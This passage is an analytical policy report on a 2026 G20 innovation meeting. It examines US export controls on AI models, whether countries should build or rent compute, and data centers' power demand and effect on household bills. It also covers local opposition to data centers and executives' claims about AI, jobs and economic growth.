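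Ownership would matter more if the United States cut off rented computers, and the June order made that easier to imagine. Mayer Brown points out that in three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In June the department treated remote access to a model as an export. It might use the same reasoning to claim the power to stop foreigners from using American cloud computers for any purpose. The law is unsettled. A Fable customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order, and a bill in Congress would give the department explicit authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that authority now.

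A country that rented computers from American companies would lose access to them in a cut-off, unlike a country with its own data center. The French council thought a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary cloud hosting was unlikely, but it mentioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who has had no access to American digital services since the United States sanctioned him in 2025. A government could also guard against this risk by renting from a company outside American control, if that company had enough chips.

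Owners are also exposed to export controls when they buy chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put much of eastern Europe in a group with less access to advanced chips than western Europe. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it, but in September officials were still debating a replacement, Axios reported. If a new rule stopped further deliveries, chips already in the country would keep working, so an owner would have a few years to find another source.

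AI Frontiers also suggests that hosting data centers makes a cut-off less likely. If American developers needed European computers, cutting Europe off would hurt them more, and they would lobby against it. This is in tension with the French council's advice to use the capacity for European developers, since a chip cannot serve both at once. The leverage is also probably modest. In June the administration was willing to take Anthropic's best models away from American customers and from some of the engineers who build them, so losing some foreign data centers might not have changed its mind.

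### What the United States wants to sell

The US government wants countries to buy American technology whether they build or rent. Its American AI Exports Program promotes what officials call "full-stack" packages, which combine chips and servers with AI models, data systems and cloud services, according to the law firm Steptoe. William Kimmitt, a US Department of Commerce official, said in a department press release that the aim was for the next generation of AI infrastructure to be "built on American technology, standards, and values". The department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) reports that groups of companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline of 30 June.

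A country that buys such a package may well own the building and the computers, but it will depend on American companies for most of what makes them useful. For Washington, this is about as good as having the country rent. Kratsios promoted the same idea in India in February, calling American AI "the gold standard" and offering American-backed financing, according to Benzinga's *US to Tell G20* (2026).

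Applications were due on the same day the government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department was running both policies, asking allies to rely on American AI while showing them that it could cut off their access. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), export licenses for companies in the program may get priority review. This helps foreign buyers only because the licenses can otherwise be slow or uncertain.

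Lutnick also argues that the Chinese alternative will stay second best. He told Axios that China's open-weight models learn from American ones, as a student learns from a teacher. If he is right, customers who switch to those models will always be somewhat behind, though for many purposes they may not mind. AI Frontiers observes that companies often choose cheaper Chinese models because they are good enough.

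The day Altman spoke in Chapel Hill, Lutnick told CNBC that the administration was preparing new tariffs on semiconductors. He said companies that build in the United States would not pay them, and others should "expect to pay to enter the greatest market in the world", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). He announced no rates. Politico had reported the week before that one proposal would extend the tariffs to products containing chips, including data center servers. A 25% tariff on certain advanced chips has been in force since 15 January, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, but it applies to chips not intended for use in the United States.

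A broad tariff on servers could make it more expensive to rent from American data centers. In the example above, Nvidia's share of the cost of each chip is $70,000, using Huang's figure of $35 billion per gigawatt. A 25% tariff on that share would add $17,500, or $0.40 per hour of the chip's life, and an American cloud company would try to pass this on to its customers. A data center in Germany that imported the same equipment directly from Asia would not pay the tariff. This would give other countries a reason to build their own data centers or rent from each other, which Lutnick does not want. Tariff relief for companies that manufacture in America could prevent much of this effect.

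### What governments are choosing

Many governments are choosing to both build and rent, and the European Union is the largest example. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids to build at least seven "AI gigafactories", its name for very large AI data centers, with up to €10 billion of EU and national money and an expected €20 billion from private investors, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). Bids are due by 12 November. The EU expects to choose the winners by early 2027 and construction to begin that year.

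The plan combines building at the European level with renting at the national level. Groups of companies will build and run the sites, and the EU's supercomputing body and several member states will buy time on them, as EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes. This should keep the chips in use more of the time than 27 separate national systems would, and it puts the computers under European law. Europe would still depend on American hardware. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make sure the builders can get chips, according to CDE Almería, a European documentation center in Spain.

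The gigafactories are also smaller than their name suggests. If all of the €30 billion ($34 billion, according to DW (2026)) went into construction at Huang's prices, it would pay for 0.6 or 0.7 GW, or less than 0.1 GW for each of the seven sites. Meta alone plans to invest $125 billion this year, according to AI Frontiers. The European sites could do a lot of work for universities, governments and smaller companies, and they could run open-weight models if American services stopped. But they are unlikely to let European developers catch up with the American leaders.

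In Britain, the telecommunications company BT and the data center company Nscale are planning an even smaller project, with 14 megawatts of sovereign capacity, according to the trade magazine Capacity (2026). That is enough to power about 7,000 chips of the kind in the example. It might suit a country that does sensitive public work on its own computers and rents others for ordinary use.

China has less choice about whether to build or rent. The United States bars Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips. Lutnick indicated in Chapel Hill that he saw no reason to relax the ban, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*. Anthropic also withholds its most powerful models from China, although no lasting American rule requires it to. For a large country in that position, building its own data centers and models is the obvious course.

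America's allies are mostly hedging. In late June, while the controls on Anthropic's models were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for AI. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

Some governments may also come to prefer renting for the reason Altman gave, which is that they do not want data centers in their own countries. On 4 September, two days after he spoke, Thailand suspended construction of 49 data centers while its regulators wrote new rules on safety and resource use.

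## Electricity supply and local opposition to data centers

Elon Musk warned the G20 of a power shortage, citing analysts who expected a gap of at least 15 GW in 2027 "for AI chips", according to IANS's *Musk warns G20 of looming AI power crunch* (2026). He said production of those chips was growing by 40% to 50% a year, while available power outside China was growing by only 10% to 20%.

Musk did cite the 15 GW figure in his speech. A summary he posted the same day, written by his company's Grok AI, repeats the figure and calls it a consensus, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Musk warns G20 of a 15 gigawatt AI power shortfall by 2027* (2026). But IANS does not name the analysts, so the numbers need checking against other data.

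### Testing the 15 GW shortfall

The growth rate of 10% to 20% cannot apply to electricity as a whole. *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), forecasts that world demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. For 2026, the IEA expects growth of 5.5% in China and about 2% in both the United States and the European Union. China uses a little over a third of the world's electricity, so demand in all other countries combined is growing by roughly 2.5%. Supply can grow somewhat faster than demand, but hardly four to eight times as fast.

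Musk probably meant the power available to data centers. Their electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, and use by AI-focused data centers grew by 50%, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Those rates are close to his figures for power and chips. But AI data centers got enough power to grow much faster than the sector as a whole, which weakens his argument. This was possible because they were still only about a third of the sector and took roughly three-quarters of the new electricity.

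His numbers do fit together under one assumption. The IEA expects AI-focused data centers to triple their electricity use by 2030, to about 465 terawatt-hours (TWh), according to the market brief *IEA: AI Data Center Energy Demand Jumped 50% in 2025*. That implies about 155 TWh in 2025, or an average draw of 18 GW. Suppose that chips and power were in balance that year, and that they then grew for two years at the middle of Musk's ranges, 45% and 15%:

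18 GW × 1.45² − 18 GW × 1.15² = 38 GW − 24 GW = 14 GW

The ends of Musk's ranges give a gap of 9 to 19 GW, so 15 GW is a reasonable estimate. But the estimate depends heavily on how fast power for AI can grow. If that growth slows from 50% a year to 35%, rather than to 15%, the gap is only 5 GW. The chips may also arrive more slowly than Musk expects, because the IEA reports a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory they need and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

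There is good evidence that power constraints are already delaying projects. JPMorgan reported that builders had not started more than 60% of the data centers due for completion in 2027, and that another 7% were behind schedule. The bank relied on an analysis of satellite images, and the main causes were power constraints and local opposition, according to *马斯克预警AI行业电力缺口* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in late 2025 that his company could end up with chips in storage because it lacked powered buildings for them. In November 2026, the IEA warned in its yearly outlook that data center investment was pushing power grids close to their limits, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026).

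A shortfall of this kind would usually cause idle chips, late openings and higher prices for the compute that does have power, rather than blackouts. That would hurt a country that rents compute, as Altman said countries could, but a country that had ordered chips without arranging a grid connection would be worse off. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, IEA, 2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks, with delays measured in years. A government that began planning a power station after Musk spoke would not have it running in 2027.

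Musk also promoted his own company's solution, saying that Google and Anthropic rent compute from SpaceX because it built its own power generation, Huxiu reports. Many American developers want to generate their own power from natural gas, and Kauf counts 47 GW of such projects. Satellite tracking showed that only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States.

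On-site power is expensive because a data center needs spare generators to keep running during repairs. The IEA calculates that a developer has to install 30% to 70% more gas-fired capacity than the data center needs. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the agency doubts that a developer ordering one now would necessarily get power sooner than from the grid.

Musk told the ministers that the shortage was an opportunity for countries to "construct a lot of power and offer that to AI companies" in return for taxes and fees. This is sensible advice for a country with cheap gas, ample hydropower or spare nuclear capacity. It is riskier for a country that would have to borrow to build power stations, which would be left with the debt if the AI companies went elsewhere.

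### Huang's 100 GW and the IEA's forecast

The roughly 100 GW that Jensen Huang forecasts by the end of the decade would use 876 TWh of electricity a year at full load, or 8.76 TWh per gigawatt.

The IEA forecasts that data centers worldwide will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of global electricity demand. They already used 485 TWh in 2025, so the IEA expects an increase of 465 TWh. Huang's new sites would need almost twice that increase if they ran at full load.

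The new data centers won't run at full load. Operators install servers gradually and, according to the IEA, often request a larger grid connection than they need at first. If the new sites drew an average of 53% of their rated power, 100 GW would use about the 465 TWh in the agency's forecast. Sites that open late in 2030 would also draw power for only a few months that year.

The IEA's investment forecast suggests that the agency and Huang expect a similar amount of construction. In its full report, the IEA (2026) forecasts $3.9 trillion of investment in data centers between 2026 and 2030. It estimates that the most advanced ones cost $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, or $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, slightly below Huang's $50 billion to $60 billion. At the IEA's cost, the total investment would pay for 78 to 98 GW. This is only a rough check, because some of the money will replace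 old servers without adding capacity, and ordinary data centers cost less per kilowatt.

AI data centers probably use more than 53% of their capacity on average, though. At 70%, Huang's 100 GW would use 613 TWh a year, about 150 TWh more than the growth the IEA expects. Either Huang is somewhat too optimistic about construction, or part of his 100 GW replaces older capacity, or the IEA's forecast is too low.

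The IEA's forecast that data centers will use 950 TWh in 2030 could well be too low. The agency kept its central forecast near the 2025 one despite booming investment because it expected bottlenecks to hold back construction, and in November it still expected demand to roughly double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Yet Huxiu cites guidance from China's energy administration that Chinese data centers alone will use 800 TWh in 2030. Under the IEA's forecast, that would leave 150 TWh for the rest of the world, less than American data centers use now. The Chinese figure may cover more kinds of facility, but a difference this large suggests that 950 TWh is a cautious estimate rather than an upper limit.

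Data centers' electricity use is hard to forecast because two large trends push it in opposite directions. The energy AI uses for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, according to the IEA. But people are giving AI much bigger tasks, and a long job for an AI agent can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short written answer. A modest error about either trend would change the forecast for 2030 by hundreds of terawatt-hours.

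### How a data center changes other customers' bills

Many Americans blame data centers for rising electricity bills. David Sacks told the meeting, "Data centers, if done right, bring electricity costs down, not up", according to ABC11's *G20 Innovation Ministerial talks spotlight AI, data centers* (2026). Both effects are possible, and the IEA reaches much the same conclusion. The result depends on how much the utility has to build and who pays for it.

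Part of an electricity bill pays for fuel, which the utility burns only when customers use power. Much of the rest pays for power stations and lines, which cost nearly the same however much power customers use. A new customer who uses spare capacity in existing power stations and lines helps pay for them, so everyone else can pay less. The IEA compares this to an airline that can charge less per ticket on a route where planes are reliably full.

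A large data center usually needs new equipment as well, so the utility may have to build a substation and strengthen the lines that supply it. If there are too few power stations to meet demand at the busiest hours, the utility also has to build more or buy power from other producers. Where producers sell power in a market, scarcity raises the price of all the electricity sold, including what households use. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and 12 other states, holds auctions to make sure enough capacity will be available. Its independent monitor estimated that data centers, mostly ones not yet built, added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for 2025–26.

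Regulators, which in the United States are mainly state utility commissions, then decide how to divide the cost. They can spread the cost of a new line over all customers or make the data center pay for whatever the utility builds for it. They can also require the data center to pay a minimum amount even if it uses less power than it asked for. According to Huxiu, South Korea's state power company has proposed stricter terms for chip factories, asking Samsung and SK Hynix to pay 25 trillion won of electricity charges in advance to fund the grid for a new industrial site.

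Suppose that a utility sells 20 TWh a year at $120 per megawatt-hour, of which $40 is for fuel and $80 for plants and lines. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year pays $1,200. Then a data center arrives that will use 4 TWh a year, a little under half a gigawatt running continuously. It pays for its own fuel and contributes $60 per megawatt-hour toward plants and lines. This is less than households pay, because it does not need the small wires that run down every street. Its contribution is therefore $240 million a year, and the household's bill changes by

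(new yearly cost of plants and lines − data center's contribution) ÷ 20 TWh × 10 megawatt-hours

If the utility has spare plants and needs only $80 million a year of new equipment, $160 million is left over and the household saves $80. If it has to spend $3.3 billion on plants and lines, and repays this at 12% a year, the new cost is about $400 million a year and the household pays $80 more.

| Situation | New cost per year | Data center's contribution | Change in household bill |
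|---|---|---|---|
| Spare power stations, few upgrades | $80 million | $240 million | −$80 |
| New power stations and lines | $400 million | $240 million | +$80 |
| The same, but the data center uses half the power it asked for | $400 million | $120 million | +$140 |
| The same, but the data center has to pay the full cost | $400 million | $400 million | None |
| Data center off the grid with its own gas plant | None | None | None, or +$20 if fuel costs rise by 5% |

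Households fare worst when a utility builds for a data center that is never completed or uses less power than planned. This can happen because AI companies often change their plans faster than a utility can build a power station. Requiring a minimum payment from the data center's owner protects households from this risk, and the owner is better placed to bear it because it knows its own plans.

Self-supplied power keeps the cost of a data center off household bills, but it doesn't lower those bills. Sacks said that AI companies would bring costs down by generating new power, but could raise prices if they competed with residents for power from the grid. To lower costs, the companies would have to sell power to the grid when others need it. A data center disconnected from the grid doesn't help households pay for existing lines and plants, and it may compete with the utility for gas and turbines.

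Utilities build enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so a data center that could use batteries or postpone some work during those hours would need much less new capacity. The IEA recommends faster grid connections for data centers that agree to this flexibility. Operators can often delay AI training by an hour, but they usually can't delay responses to customers.

The evidence from actual prices is mixed. Kauf compared electricity demand and inflation-adjusted retail prices in American states and in European and Asian countries from 2019 to 2024, and found that higher demand did not necessarily go with higher prices. But the comparison ends before much of the AI construction, and companies tend to build data centers where power is cheap and plentiful, so it may understate their effect on prices elsewhere. The IEA found that average American wholesale prices in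 the second quarter of 2026 were largely unchanged from a year earlier, while those in the European Union and Japan rose by more than 30% because of the disruption to gas supplies from the Middle East.

Wholesale prices leave out the cost of wires, which now pushes up American electricity costs more than generation does, according to an analysis cited by Huxiu. Early this year, three regional grid operators won approval for $75 billion of new transmission, which will serve data centers and other customers. If households pay too much for data centers, it will probably be through charges for shared lines like these, because it is hard to tell which customer made a shared line necessary.

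### Water, air and noise

Residents also complain about air and noise pollution and water shortages, as Gizmodo reported from Chapel Hill. These effects are mostly local, which is one reason national averages do little to reassure people living nearby. Kauf found that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States were within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people.

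Many data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, less than the country's public water systems supply in half a day. But one large site can strain a small town's supply in a dry summer. Operators can use closed cooling systems that consume very little water, but these usually need more electricity.

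When a data center supplies its own power, residents may pay less of the cost through their electricity bills, but gas turbines and diesel backup generators pollute the air and may harm residents' health. In Memphis, Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its data center before it had air permits for them, arguing that temporary turbines did not need any. The county granted permits for 15 turbines in July 2025, after months of protest. A government that requires data centers to supply their own power should therefore limit emissions and noise at the same time.

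Data centers affect the climate less than the attention to the issue suggests, but their effect is growing. The IEA expects their emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector.

### Protests, polls and moratoriums

The protesters gathered outside the Carolina Inn on the morning of Wednesday, 2 September, while Altman and Huang were inside. AFP and Huxiu's *黄仁勋：这场AI革命最坏的结果就是，你没有利用它* (2026) put their number at 100 to 200. Quiroz-Gutierrez, who interviewed several of them for Fortune, wrote that there were hundreds. The counts are not far apart, and people come and go during a demonstration, so about 200 is a fair guess.

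A student named Rob said that data centers were polluting water and air in many communities. Melisande Timblin, a graduate of the university, said developers promised lasting jobs but delivered a few years of construction work. John Montavon, a former teacher, doubted that the people inside the hotel should decide how AI develops, though he was not against the technology.

Reuters provides better evidence of the scale of the opposition. It counted 142 demonstrations against data centers in 42 states in July, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The count does not measure attendance, but it does show that the opposition is spread across most of the country and is not confined to a few places with many data centers.

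In an Economist/YouGov poll published in the week of the meeting, two-thirds of Americans opposed building a data center in their local area. These polls usually question about 1,500 adults from YouGov's online panel and weight the answers to match the population, so sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large majority. The question's wording matters more, because people who use ChatGPT every day may still want its computers in another county. The poll indicates how hard it will be to find sites, but it doesn't measure support for a national ban.

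Local governments have acted on these objections. In North Carolina, dozens have adopted moratoriums or tighter zoning rules, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. A moratorium temporarily stops new approvals, often while officials write permanent rules, but a zoning rule may only require a project to be quieter or farther from houses. The combined count doesn't show how many places have stopped construction. ABC11, citing the directory Data Center Map, reported that the state already has 97 data centers.

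Local opposition and related obstacles blocked or delayed about $130 billion of American projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research project Data Center Watch reported by Huxiu. This total includes the full value of projects that were only delayed, so the amount permanently lost is surely much smaller. At Huang's prices, $130 billion would build more than 2 GW of capacity. If the shortage Musk predicts for 2027 occurs, local opposition will be one of its causes.

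### Loudoun County and the case for accepting data centers

Loudoun County in Virginia has the highest concentration of data centers in the world and is the industry's best example of a community that has benefited from them. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, county officials have lowered the residential property tax rate every year for the past decade because data centers bring in so much revenue. Data centers add few children to the schools and little traffic to the roads once they are built, so most of the taxes they pay can fund other services or tax cuts.

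Other counties are unlikely to get the same result. Much of Loudoun's revenue comes from a yearly tax on computer equipment, which brings in a lot because servers are expensive and owners keep replacing them. A county that taxes only land and buildings, or gives a developer a long tax exemption to win the project, will collect far less. Loudoun's success also costs the state money. Virginia's legislative auditor found that the state gave up $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year by exempting data center equipment from sales tax.

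The effects on electricity also reach well beyond Loudoun County. Data centers use about 5% of American electricity but more than 25% of Virginia's, according to figures from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, cited by Huxiu. A family elsewhere in Virginia can help pay for new power lines without sharing in the county's tax revenue. This is a good argument for charging data centers the full cost of their power, even if Loudoun made a good bargain.

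President Trump took a much harder line on 31 August, the day before the meeting began, calling opponents of data centers "backwards and poor", TechCentral.ie reported. He argued that the projects make communities richer, so places that turn them away will be left behind, much as Huang warned countries that fail to use AI. Loudoun's experience supports Trump's claim about wealth. But a county, like a country, can refuse a data center and still use AI, and whether it loses money by refusing depends on the project's taxes and costs.

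Michael Kratsios took a gentler line with the ministers the next day. Asked about local moratoriums, he said Trump had made clear in his post that "ultimately, this is a community decision", and that data centers could be very beneficial if their owners "build, bring or buy all their own power". If the decision belongs to the community, a moratorium is a legitimate choice, and calling people backward for making it is unlikely to make them more comfortable with data centers.

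Gizmodo reported that Tom Brown of Anthropic praised Trump's argument on stage, but the article paraphrases Brown, and the only words it quotes on the subject, "backwards and poor", are Trump's. Brown may have endorsed only the claim that data centers enrich the places that host them, which would fit his comparison with the railroads. There is no good basis for saying he insulted the opponents himself.

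### Data centers in the November elections

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, data centers had become an issue for both parties. Even in Texas, which has the second-most data centers of any state, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, introduced stricter rules during a close race for re-election. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, a Republican running for the US Senate, also hardened his position. Both men were moving away from a Republican president on business regulation, probably because they had seen polling that worried them.

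The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on electricity bills that they blamed on data centers, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). But the results are weak evidence of how much voters cared about the issue. Paxton lost to the Democrat James Talarico despite his tougher line on data centers, and the two men differed on many other issues. Where both candidates criticize data centers, the vote is little guide to voters' views on them.

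*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. For the companies that spoke in Chapel Hill, those local votes may matter as much as the change of control in Congress, because counties and towns usually decide whether a data center can be built on a particular site.

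## Jobs and the distribution of AI's gains

Jensen Huang told the ministers that it was "just nonsense" to think AI would eliminate all jobs. "The tasks are going to be automated, but our jobs' purpose remain," he said, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The first remark is easy to accept, since hardly anyone predicts that every job will disappear soon. The second matters more, because in it Huang explains how AI could take over much of people's work without putting them out of work.

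### Tasks and purpose

Huang distinguishes a job's purpose from the many tasks a worker does to serve it. He expanded on this in July at an event for startup founders, using radiology as his example (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs*). Radiologists read scans, but they also advise other doctors, and some perform procedures. Huang argued that if AI speeds up the reading, hospitals can admit more of the patients who are waiting and will need more nurses and radiologists to treat them.

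He accepts that some jobs will disappear. "If your job is just to chop vegetables, Cuisinart's gonna replace you," he told the podcaster Joe Rogan (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In 2025 he told CNN that productivity gains across the economy turn into job losses "if the world runs out of ideas" (Fortune, 2025).

For a single occupation, the condition is easier to state exactly:

number of jobs = output × human hours per unit of output ÷ hours per worker

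AI reduces the human hours per unit. The number of jobs rises only if output grows by enough to make up for that.

| Share of the human work that AI saves | Growth in output needed to keep every job |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

These figures are hard to reach because prices usually fall by less than labor does. If wages are half the price of a service and AI halves the labor, the price can fall by only a quarter. To keep the same amount of work for employees, customers would have to buy twice as much in response to a 25% discount. This is most likely where cost or waiting has kept many people from getting something they want.

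Demand for radiology has grown faster than radiologists' productivity in the past. Faster scanners and digital images reduced the work in each CT scan, and doctors found many more reasons to order one. The radiation researchers David Brenner and Eric Hall estimated that Americans had about 3 million CT scans in 1980 and 62 million in 2006. The country needed more radiologists, even though each could read far more images.

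The evidence that AI is now having the same effect is weaker. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a study that found the number of practicing American radiologists grew about 12% from 2010 to 2022. But the population also aged and grew about 8% in those years, and most hospitals made little use of AI until near the end of the period. The figure does show that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was wrong in 2016 to say that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly. Huang's point about the backlog is also only partly reassuring, because a backlog protects jobs only until the hospital clears it.

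Customer service is a likely example of the opposite outcome. People contact a company when something goes wrong, such as a late parcel or a wrong bill, so making calls cheaper to handle would probably not lead to many more of them. Companies mostly treat these calls as a cost, and if AI handles half of them, managers have little reason to keep as many staff. Goldman Sachs estimated earlier this year that AI was eliminating a net 11,000 jobs a month in the American industries it affects most, which include customer service, marketing and graphic design. That is about 130,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of American employment. The bank gave one figure for the whole group, so we can't tell from it how many jobs were lost in customer service.

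Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judged the effects on the labor market to be "small and somewhat mixed" in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, with some evidence of harm to early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. Beginners often do the routine tasks that AI does best. An accounting firm may hire fewer graduates even if it keeps its partners and its purpose, so Huang's distinction offers those graduates little reassurance.

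The distinction also depends on some tasks remaining that AI can't do. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界, Elon Musk told the same ministers that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do all digital work, meaning work that doesn't involve physically moving things. If he is right, the purpose of a tax adviser's job will remain, but clients may not need a person to fulfill it. Most telephone operators were no longer needed once callers could dial for themselves. Huang expects people to keep supplying the goals and the knowledge of a particular business. That is plausible for the next few years but much less certain once AI can learn the business too.

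### Softer warnings from Altman and Amodei

Other AI executives used to be gloomier about jobs than Huang. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in an Axios interview that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear in one to five years, and that unemployment could reach 20%. He has since retreated from this and says automation may expand people's responsibilities. Sam Altman once said that even a chief executive's job was not safe from AI, but in May 2026 he said AI would not cause a global "jobs apocalypse".

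Mass job losses have not appeared, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted after the Chapel Hill meeting, and that is one reason to soften the warnings. But Amodei's original forecast runs until May 2030, so it is too early to say that it failed. Progress in AI has not slowed, and Carollo and colleagues think most of the transition is still ahead. The Goldman economist Joseph Briggs has estimated that AI could displace about 15 million American workers over the next decade, or 9% of the workforce. Many of them would find other jobs, but the displacement would average 125,000 workers a month, about eleven times the net losses that Goldman measures now.

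The executives also have a commercial reason to sound more hopeful. Frightening forecasts about jobs have made AI unpopular, and the executives' companies need customers, investors and places to build. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has instead become less hopeful. He warned in August that people were underestimating AI and that it could lead to massive unemployment, according to Fore (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'*.

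### The growth forecasts

The executives' larger promise was that AI would make the world much richer. Musk predicted that it would expand the global economy by 20% to 30%, or $20 trillion to $30 trillion a year, TechCentral.ie reported. The world now produces about $120 trillion a year, so he was probably rounding to $100 trillion. The published accounts give no date for the increase. If it took ten years, it would add about 2 to 2.5 percentage points to annual growth, which is normally about 3%.

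The 20% to 30% forecast is surprisingly modest next to Musk's other predictions. He expects AI to be able to do all digital work by the end of 2027, and he offered to bet that at least a billion humanoid robots would be working within ten years, each producing as much as five people. That would be like adding 5 billion workers to the 3.7 billion or so the world has now. With enough energy and materials, output could more than double. Either the 20% to 30% is an early stage of what he expects, or he made the two forecasts separately.

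Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution assumes that someone builds human-level AI and that businesses everywhere use it. The forecast could mean several things. British output per person roughly doubled in the century after 1760, growing about 0.7% a year. If Hassabis meant ten times that growth rate, incomes would grow 7% a year and double every decade. South Korea grew about that fast for a generation while catching up with richer countries, but no country that was already among the richest has done so. If he meant ten times the total gain, incomes would rise to eleven times their starting level over some unstated period.

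The effects that economists can measure so far are much smaller. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare actual output with what it would have been if data center investment had stayed on its earlier trend. The extra investment had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Adding the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and encourages them to spend, brought the total to about 0.6%.

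Imports explain most of the difference between the large spending and its small effect on GDP. Companies were spending an extra 1.3% of GDP on data centers and their equipment, but imported equipment accounted for about one percentage point of that. GDP counts only what a country produces, so when an American company buys a server from Taiwan, statisticians add the price under investment and subtract the same amount under imports. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) reached a similar result using the official accounts for the third quarter, in which the contributions of AI investment and AI imports were about equal in size.

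According to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026), the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in that quarter, its fastest in a year. AI and strong consumer spending both contributed. Furman's result suggests that most of the ministers' countries would get little boost from construction itself. A country that followed Huang's advice to build, but imported nearly all the equipment, would gain little more than the work of constructing the building and supplying its power. South Korea, which makes memory chips, gains from data centers that other countries build.

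Furman's estimate measures spending on AI, while Musk and Hassabis were predicting what people will produce with it, so the estimate doesn't refute them. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues found that the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly predates today's AI tools, and that most companies still use the tools lightly or not at all. They nevertheless expect large and lasting gains. They did most of their analysis in June, and AI has improved considerably since then, so their measurements may already be somewhat low. Still, the forecast of a 20% larger economy is about AI that does much more than today's, and a gain of that size doesn't yet appear in the data.

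### Building jobs and permanent jobs

Mark Zuckerberg told the ministers that data centers would need "hundreds of thousands and maybe millions of jobs" in the skilled trades. Huang had gone further in 2025, when he told Britain's Channel 4 News that the skilled trades would have to keep "doubling and doubling and doubling every single year", as Fore reported. He can't have meant this literally, because four years of doubling would take the number of electricians in the United States from about 800,000 to nearly 13 million.

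In Chapel Hill, Huang made the more careful claim that AI investment was creating "hundreds of thousands" of jobs, according to ABC11. Furman's results support this. He estimates that the construction boom has lowered American unemployment by about 0.1 percentage point, or roughly 170,000 people, and that the construction and stock market booms together have lowered it by 0.3 points, or about 500,000 people.

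Most of the jobs at a data center end when construction does, as one of the protesters outside the hotel complained. When Louisiana announced Meta's data center in Richland Parish in December 2024, for example, the state expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak and at least 500 permanent jobs. The project was to cost $10 billion, or up to $20 million for each permanent job. These were forecasts, and Meta has since expanded the project, but the ratio of ten builders to one permanent worker fits the general view that data centers need few people to run them. Neel Kashkari, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, made the same point, according to the Oman Observer's *There are two economies*.

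The Louisiana figures also provide a rough check on Zuckerberg's. Meta planned the site at about 2 GW and expected up to 2,500 builders and about 250 permanent workers per gigawatt. If the industry builds the 100 GW that Huang forecasts by the end of 2030, and each site takes three years, about 70 GW would be under construction at any time. That would employ up to 175,000 builders worldwide, and the finished data centers would employ about 25,000 people. Power stations, transmission lines and equipment factories need many more workers, so "hundreds of thousands" is reasonable, but "millions" is possible only with a very broad count.

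Some of these workers would have had other jobs anyway. Furman reports that American spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell by 13% in the past year, after adjusting for costs. Rainey reports that investment in housing fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter. Data centers are one cause of these declines, because they compete with other builders for loans and electricians. An electrician who moves from a housing project to a data center usually earns more, but the move adds to total employment only if someone else takes the old job.

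Data center work can still matter a great deal to a small place. A huge data center is going up in Piketon, Ohio, in a county of fewer than 27,000 people where the median household earns about $55,000. Fore found an advertisement for a manager of power projects there, paying $140,000 to $170,000. That salary is probably not typical of the site, and the best-paid jobs may go to people from elsewhere.

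### Who owns the gains

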